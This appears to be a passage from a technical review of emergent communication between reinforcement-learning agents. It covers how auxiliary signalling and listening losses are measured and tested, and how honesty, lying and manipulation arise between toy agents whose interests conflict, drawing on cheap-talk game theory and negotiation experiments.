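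A low score is still informative. If a speaker's messages carry no information about its history, they cannot tell the listener anything about what the speaker has seen, whatever objective it was trained on. A high score is also still largely informative if training did not reward that measure. For example, if only the speaker has an auxiliary loss, the listener must learn to respond to messages through the task reward, so a strong response suggests that responding was useful. This reasoning does not apply when researchers use both losses, though that combination was the most reliable in *Treasure Hunt*.

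Lin and colleagues note that their autoencoder's training objective already optimises positive signalling, so they evaluate it by how much reward the agents gain from having a communication channel. By that measure, the two losses helped far more in RedBlueDoors than in the CIFAR Game, although they encourage signalling and listening in both.

### Comparing rewards and scrambling messages

A gain in reward is good evidence of communication if the comparison is fair. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. Removing the channel after training is less reliable, because the unfamiliar input may disrupt the agents. The evidence is strongest when the designer can calculate the best possible reward without messages. In the digit task that reward is 0.1, so a pair that earns 0.9 must be passing information.

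Most games have no such clear limit. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that the parts of a network that handle messages add capacity, which may help an agent learn even if it never communicates. The speaker's loss may also help an agent choose its own actions if actions and messages share layers, because it trains the messages to distinguish situations. A comparison of rewards can also miss real communication, because agents without a channel may reach the same reward by learning a convention that makes messages unnecessary.

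Scrambling the messages during training controls for the extra capacity and for the side effects of the losses. The control agents keep the same networks, channel and auxiliary losses, but receive random symbols. Any advantage the normal agents have over these controls must come from what the messages contain. The pair that communicates about the colour of the light would have no advantage.

Scrambling also has limits. It compares training conditions, so it shows what a method tends to produce, not whether a particular pair of agents communicates. If both agents see the same random replacement, as they did in the matrix games, they can still use it as a shared coin toss to coordinate their actions. Scrambling the symbols would also not disrupt information that agents convey by other means. Lazaridou and Baroni cite two studies in which agents exchanged information through the number of turns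 they took before ending the game, regardless of what they said.

### Changing one message at a time

A researcher can test whether a particular listener responds to messages by overriding the ones it receives, as Eccles and colleagues did in *Treasure Hunt*. If the listener's behaviour changes, the messages have a causal effect, but the test shows this only for the symbols and situations tried, and the effect may not be useful.

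The researcher also has to keep everything else the listener sees the same. Lowe and colleagues show why with an example in which one agent always announces its next action truthfully and the other chooses its best response. The payoffs change at random each round, so the best response to a given announcement changes too. Over many rounds, the second agent takes both actions equally often after every message. A metric called *instantaneous coordination*, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action, is then zero on average, although the second agent relies on every message.

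Measures based only on observation can also overestimate listening. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it received, and treats high accuracy as positive listening. But in its predator-prey game, two predators may see the same prey, and one predator's message would then help to predict the other's movement even if the other ignored it. The paper's signalling measure has a related problem. Each agent's action network receives the scores from which the agent chose its own message, so its messages and actions are likely to be related whether or not the messages inform anyone else.

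A test that takes less computation is to inspect the weights that connect incoming messages to the rest of the listener's network. If they are all zero, the listener cannot be responding to the messages. But large weights are weak evidence that it is responding. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, even though the messages had almost no effect.

Separate networks for messages and actions remove the accidental correlation that comes from shared layers. They don't remove correlation that the speaker's loss is designed to create, because a separate message network can learn to report the colour of the light just as well. Separating the networks also changes how the agents learn, so even if the correlation disappears, the agents with shared networks may still have been using their messages.

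### Switching the losses off

If the losses are needed only to start communication, as Eccles and colleagues intended, a useful protocol should persist without them. A researcher could test this by *annealing* the losses (gradually reducing their weights to zero) and then continuing to train on the task reward alone.

There appears to be no published test of annealing for these two losses. The coin game suggests that the result would depend on the task. In the pair that communicates about the colour of the light, a listener that can pass for 0.6 points will learn to do so once nothing rewards it for responding, and the listening score will collapse. If the listener has to guess, responding to the colour doesn't lower its reward, so the useless protocol could persist indefinitely. A small entropy bonus on the messages would make the test more informative, because it would gradually break down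 a code that earns no reward.

A protocol can collapse even if it was useful. In the social deduction experiments of Sarkar and colleagues, a model that could already identify the imposter lost this skill when trained only on the game's outcome. The task reward was apparently too weak or too noisy to maintain it. The comparison is only suggestive, because their listening objective used the right answer and the loss of Eccles and colleagues does not.

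Annealing is therefore most informative when the reward stays high after the losses are removed. This would show that the agents no longer need the losses, and a comparison with scrambled-message controls could show that the reward still depends on what the messages say.

### Stricter definitions

Another response is to define positive signalling and positive listening more strictly, as Cope and Schoots (2021) propose in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*. Their agents have to agree on a code with an unfamiliar partner during a single episode, so Cope and Schoots need to know which earlier observations and messages affect what an agent does now.

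Their version of listening counts how many alternatives the listener distinguishes from the message it received. A listener has *sensitivity* s if its response to that message differs from its responses to at least s other messages. Under the original definition, it is enough to respond differently to a message than to silence. A listener that does only this has a sensitivity of 1, however large the vocabulary. (Their highest grade requires a sensitivity equal to the number of symbols or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. If there are no more symbols than observations, this is impossible as written, because a message cannot produce a different response from itself.)

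Their version of signalling asks which facts a message depends on. Let V be everything the speaker has observed and done so far, and W a part of it. The message m signals W if

P(m|V) ≠ P(m|V without W).

In the coin game with a light, this definition correctly separates a speaker that reports the coin from one that reports the colour. But it also counts a speaker as signalling the coin if it reports only whether the two features match, because once the colour is known, the message depends on how the coin fell. A listener that can't see the light learns nothing about the coin from this message. The definition can also miss real signalling. If the speaker sees the coin twice and reports it, neither sighting counts as signalled by itself, because the other already determines the message.

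Neither definition refers to reward. A listener can be highly sensitive to messages and still read every one of them backwards.

### Testing for both properties without rewarding them

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses positive signalling and positive listening only as tests after training. Its agents learn from the task reward, with no auxiliary communication objective, so a high score cannot come from training on the measure.

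The paper measures listening by the gain in reward from communication. Over five runs, the average reward rose from −2.55 to −1.11 in a predator-prey game and from −9.45 to −8.45 in a game where agents cut down trees together. Both gains were statistically significant, but they may not come entirely from listening, because the method also uses the record of who received whose messages to divide credit among the agents during training.

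The signalling test used a sample of ten messages from episodes in which an agent first saw the prey and ten from episodes in which no agent saw it. The messages about finding prey were significantly more similar to one another. But each agent's messages and action values come from the same memory network, the kind of design that produced accidental correlations in the matrix games. The similarity score is also a poor measure of whether the messages convey the prey's location, which the other predators need to know. Ten identical messages would get a perfect score and could indicate that an agent had found the prey, but not where it was.

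## Whether messages become honest when interests differ

In most of the experiments so far, the agents shared a reward, so a speaker that misled its listener lowered its own reward. When rewards differ, a speaker may gain by misleading the listener, and a message can then be informative without being honest. A message is *informative* if it depends on the speaker's situation, however the listener reads it. It is *honest* if taking it in its accepted meaning would bring a listener closer to the truth.

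Suppose the agents in the coin game have settled on A for heads and B for tails, and the speaker then starts naming the wrong side every time. The messages still carry 0.693 nats of information, and the signalling loss is the same for a speaker that always lies as for one that always tells the truth, because it scores a code and its reverse equally.

### Lying depends on trust

A listener that still guesses the side each message used to mean will now lose every round. If it keeps learning from its reward, it will reverse its reading, and the pair will again have a perfect code, with A for tails and B for heads. The speaker deceives the listener only until this reversal.

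*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard, and lying is even harder* (2015) makes a similar point about an informed outsider who sends false signals to two players. The lies work only if the players believe them, and the players should stop believing them if the game repeats forever. A listener that learns can even benefit from the lies by taking each signal to mean its opposite.

A speaker must lie only some of the time to keep deceiving a listener that learns. A listener that must guess does best to follow any speaker that is truthful in more than half of the rounds. A speaker that is truthful 75% of the time keeps its listener's trust and misleads it in a quarter of the rounds. Its messages carry only 0.131 nats of information, so occasional lying lowers the mutual information even though constant lying does not. The signalling loss still isn't a test for occasional lies, because with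 two symbols it is lowest when the speaker is right 89% of the time, whether the errors in the other 11% are accidents or lies.

Some models define deception without referring to the listener. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), players can send a cooperative signal before choosing whether to cooperate, and a signal is deceptive if it contradicts the action that follows. This definition works because the researchers fixed the signal's meaning in advance. Independent learners have no fixed code, so whether a symbol is a lie depends on how the listener currently interprets it.

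### The losses when rewards are opposed

Suppose the listener has to guess and earns 1 point for a right guess, while the speaker earns 1 point for a wrong one. If the speaker is truthful with probability ½ + e and the listener follows the message with probability ½ + d, the listener's expected score is ½ + 2ed and the speaker's is ½ − 2ed. Each agent can guarantee itself an expected score of ½, the speaker by sending random messages and the listener by guessing at random. The positive signalling loss pushes the speaker away from random messages, and the positive listening loss pushes the listener away from random guesses.

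If the speaker adopts the 89/11 code that its loss favours, a listener that works out the code earns 0.89 points and the speaker earns 0.11. The speaker would gain 0.39 points by switching to random messages, which hide its information. With the digit task's weight of 0.1, the switch would raise its weighted loss by only 0.012, whereas a constant message, which hides just as much, would raise it by 0.22.

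However, learning may not settle on noise. Near babbling, the task reward changes e at the rate −2d and d at the rate 2e, so the two agents circle as the listener learns the speaker's code and the speaker changes it. The signalling loss adds a push of about 0.28e, which makes the circles widen. During each cycle, the speaker sometimes lies to a listener that trusts it and sometimes reveals more than is in its interest. An entropy bonus on messages would make the circles shrink if it were above about 0.07, so it would protect the speaker here, although it hinders communication between partners.

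The listener's loss has a similar effect. A speaker that learns which way the listener leans can limit the listener's reward to ½ − d. For example, a listener that follows each symbol 90% of the time scores well on the loss but gets a reward of only 0.1 against a speaker that always lies. The task reward can still make the listener reverse how it interprets the symbols, but the loss discourages it from ignoring the channel. While the messages are random, nothing counteracts the loss, so the listener drifts towards responding strongly to them, which the speaker can then exploit.

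Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that in games with mixed interests, both signalling and listening can harm an agent by making it easier to exploit through the channel. They suggest that this may be less of a problem because the losses serve mainly to get agents to start using the channel. In the coin game, that depends on whether the losses go away afterwards, because even a weak loss can move an agent off its safe choice when the task reward doesn't guide it.

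### How much a biased speaker can credibly say

Agents' interests usually overlap in part. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard analysis of such cases. In its best-known example, the speaker sees a number x, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and sends a message that has no direct effect on payoffs. The listener then chooses a number y. The listener's payoff is −(y − x)² and the speaker's is −(y − x − b)², so the listener wants y to equal x and the speaker wants it to equal x + b, where b is the speaker's bias.

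Exact reports cannot last. If the listener believed every report, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would then learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add more, and so on.

Vague messages can remain in use because they don't let the speaker exaggerate slightly. With b = 0.1, suppose the speaker says "low" if x is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The listener's best choice is the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker that sees exactly 0.3 would like the listener to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers "low" for any lower number and "high" for any higher one. Neither agent gains by changing its strategy, and the messages honestly report which range x is in.

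An equilibrium with N such ranges exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so the speaker can credibly say less as the agents' interests move further apart. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven ranges, a bias of 0.1 allows at most two, and a bias of ¼ or more allows only babbling.

The signalling loss is not adjusted for this limit. The "low" and "high" messages carry 0.611 nats. With four symbols and a target of half the maximum entropy, the speaker can nearly minimise the loss by using two symbols interchangeably for each range. With 20 symbols, the loss is lowest when messages carry about 1.5 nats. To reach that, the speaker would have to reveal more than it wants to or add details that don't affect the listener's choice, such as whether x is near the edges or the middle of its range.

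### A learning speaker that never settles

Crawford and Sobel's result describes which codes are stable once agents use them, but not which codes agents will learn. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied the same game with a Q-learner as the speaker. In their simulations, the speaker saw one of 21 evenly spaced numbers and sent one of 21 messages. The listener knew the speaker's current policy and always chose the average number consistent with the message, rather than learning by reinforcement.

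When the agents' interests agreed, the speaker learned to communicate even if it started by babbling. Across 1,000 runs from that start, the final codes achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the benefit of full information. Calvano and colleagues prove a lower limit on this share, which is 98% for a grid of 21 numbers and approaches 100% as the grid becomes finer. Babbling broke down because the listener responded at once to the slightest regularity in the messages. That removes the listener's half of the deadlock, so the result is weak evidence about whether two independent learners would escape.

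The speaker's messages never ended up fully informative in these runs, even when they started that way. While the speaker explores, it sometimes sends messages at random, so a sensible listener responds to an extreme message by choosing something closer to the middle. The speaker learns to exaggerate to compensate, and comes to use the same messages for different numbers near the ends of the scale. This can happen even when the speaker and listener have identical interests. Reducing the randomness much more slowly nearly always led to fully informative messages.

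Learning never settled when the speaker and listener had conflicting interests. Calvano and colleagues prove that the speaker cannot converge to any equilibrium of the game once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring numbers, which is 0.025 here. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker sent the same message for all numbers above some cutoff. Below the cutoff it used nearly a separate message for each number, but the code kept changing. For each number, the speaker learned to send the message for a slightly higher one. The lowest message gradually fell out of use, until the listener treated it as uninformative and responded by choosing a number near the middle. The speaker then started using that message for numbers near the middle, and the cycle continued.

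Both agents nevertheless earned more on average than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The speaker kept exaggerating, but this never worked for long because the listener always tracked the current code and corrected for the exaggeration. The messages were therefore highly informative.

This depends on how fast the listener learns. Calvano and colleagues obtained similar results when the listener learned faster than the speaker, but they conjecture that a slower listener would receive less information and that the cycles might collapse into babbling. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both agents learn and still exchange substantial information. Calvano and colleagues did not use either of the two auxiliary losses.

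### Selfish negotiators and cheap talk

Early experiments with neural networks were less encouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents bargained over a pool of items in a game much like Villanger and Bojesen's *Negotiation*. Either agent could end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. Each game had a random limit of between 4 and 10 turns, and neither agent earned anything if they ran out of turns.

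Selfish agents learned from their own reward and "prosocial" agents from the sum of both rewards. Some pairs could exchange strings of meaningless symbols, some could see each other's proposals, and some could do both. The table gives the average share of the highest possible joint reward over 20 random seeds:

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
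| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Symbols helped only the prosocial agents. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. When Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the agents' private values from the messages, it was right 21% of the time for one selfish agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% by chance. For prosocial pairs, it was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second and 26% for the agent that moved first, so the second agent had become the speaker.

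Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation. They also suspected that the selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, and so couldn't punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match. Lazaridou and Baroni report that ordinary cheap talk also did poorly among self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas, which include *Cleanup* and *Harvest*.

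### When only one agent wants to communicate

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) showed that selfish agents can learn to communicate without any auxiliary loss if their interests overlap enough. In the paper's game, the speaker sees its own target on a circle and sends one symbol to the listener, which then picks a point on the circle. The listener's target is always b degrees further round than the speaker's, but the listener sees neither target. Each agent's penalty is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. At b = 0 the agents' interests are identical, and at b = 180 one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Without communication, each agent's average penalty is 90 degrees.

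The agents exchanged less information as b increased. When b was 120 degrees, communication was erratic and negligible, and at 180 degrees the messages ended up uninformative. This broadly matches Crawford and Sobel's result. The agents generally didn't settle on one code, but their penalties stayed roughly stable while the code changed, much as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The results are averages over five seeds for the best settings found in 100 searches, so they show what the agents can achieve rather than what they usually do.

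A second version replaced the symbols with real numbers, and the agents seemed to communicate better because the sum of their penalties was lower, even with strong conflict. But when b was 120 or 150 degrees, the listener found its own target almost exactly. This left the speaker with a penalty close to b, worse than the 90 degrees it would have had without communicating. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, because only one agent benefits from the information. A different continuous design avoided the problem and some runs with symbols also showed it, so they don't attribute it to continuous messages as such.

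The signalling loss could lead to the same outcome. The exploited speaker's messages depend strongly on its target and the listener responds strongly to them, so the pair would score well on both positive signalling and positive listening. The joint reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because at 120 degrees, penalties of 0 and 120 have the same sum as penalties of 60 and 60. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the sum of the squared penalties, which is 14,400 in the unequal case and 7,200 in the equal one. They also recommend counting an exchange as communication only if both agents do better than they would without it. Measures of causal influence need the same condition, because a message can influence a listener and leave it worse off.

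Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the negotiation experiment by Cao and colleagues, who had found a fairly even but unstable split between selfish agents with a symbol channel. They couldn't reproduce that split, even after consulting Cao and colleagues. Their selfish agents behaved almost exactly the same with the channel as without it, and the agent that moved first took nearly everything. To find out whether the agents were unable or unwilling to communicate, the researchers gave each agent a simple switch for revealing or hiding each part of its proposal. The second agent revealed its proposals, while the first hid everything.

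The first agent had good reason to stay silent, since it won when nobody communicated and would have had to share if its proposals were visible. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore changed how the game ended, so that a deal required one agent to repeat the other's last proposal. Both agents now did badly without a channel and better with symbols. This is good evidence that the first agent's silence in the original game was a learned strategy rather than a failure of exploration. If so, a signalling loss would have pushed the agent to give up its advantage, not helped it out of a deadlock.

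### Holding a speaker to its word

One possible response is to reward a speaker for acting as it announced. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between a message and the speaker's next action, would not work as the reward, because a speaker that always does the opposite of what it announces has perfect consistency. The designer would have to decide in advance which action each message promises and reward the speaker for taking it, which gives up the idea that meanings should emerge from training. The reward would also cover only promises about the speaker's own actions, so a speaker could still lie about the coin.

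The visible proposals in Cao and colleagues' game come close to a strict version of this idea, because an agent has to honour its proposal if the other accepts it. With visible proposals, selfish agents divided the items about equally, and each got more than half of what the pool was worth to it. The binding rule made proposals reliable, but it didn't make the agents candid about what they wanted. They still opened with ambitious demands, and between the first proposal and the final deal, one agent gave up 0.24 of its possible reward and the other 0.18.

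Another response is to make signals costly. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), the effect depended on the game. Evolving populations reached almost complete cooperation in the stag hunt, where each player does best to cooperate if the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, cooperation survived, but the most common encounter was between a cooperator and a defector.

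### What would test the losses under conflict

No published experiment appears to apply either of Eccles and colleagues' losses to a mixed-motive game. Fully competitive games are studied even less often, and *Emergent Language* found only one work in which agents compete for rewards without a common goal. It is therefore an open question whether the losses do lasting harm once communication has started.

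The circular game would suit a test because the designer can set the degree of conflict and knows each agent's expected penalty without messages, which is 90 degrees. In one group, a researcher could give the signalling loss to the speaker alone and reduce it to zero once the channel is in use, then compare the speaker's penalty with 90 degrees and with the penalty of a speaker trained without the loss. A second group would keep the loss throughout. If the losses matter only at the start, the speaker in the first group should undo any disadvantage the loss caused. If its penalty stays above 90 degrees, the listener is still exploiting a code that the loss created.

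The same design would work for the listener's loss if the researcher also froze the listener after training and trained a new speaker against it. This would measure how far a speaker can mislead a listener that no longer adapts. A listener that had learned to respond only to useful messages could still fail this test, because its responses would be suited to the old speaker's incentives.
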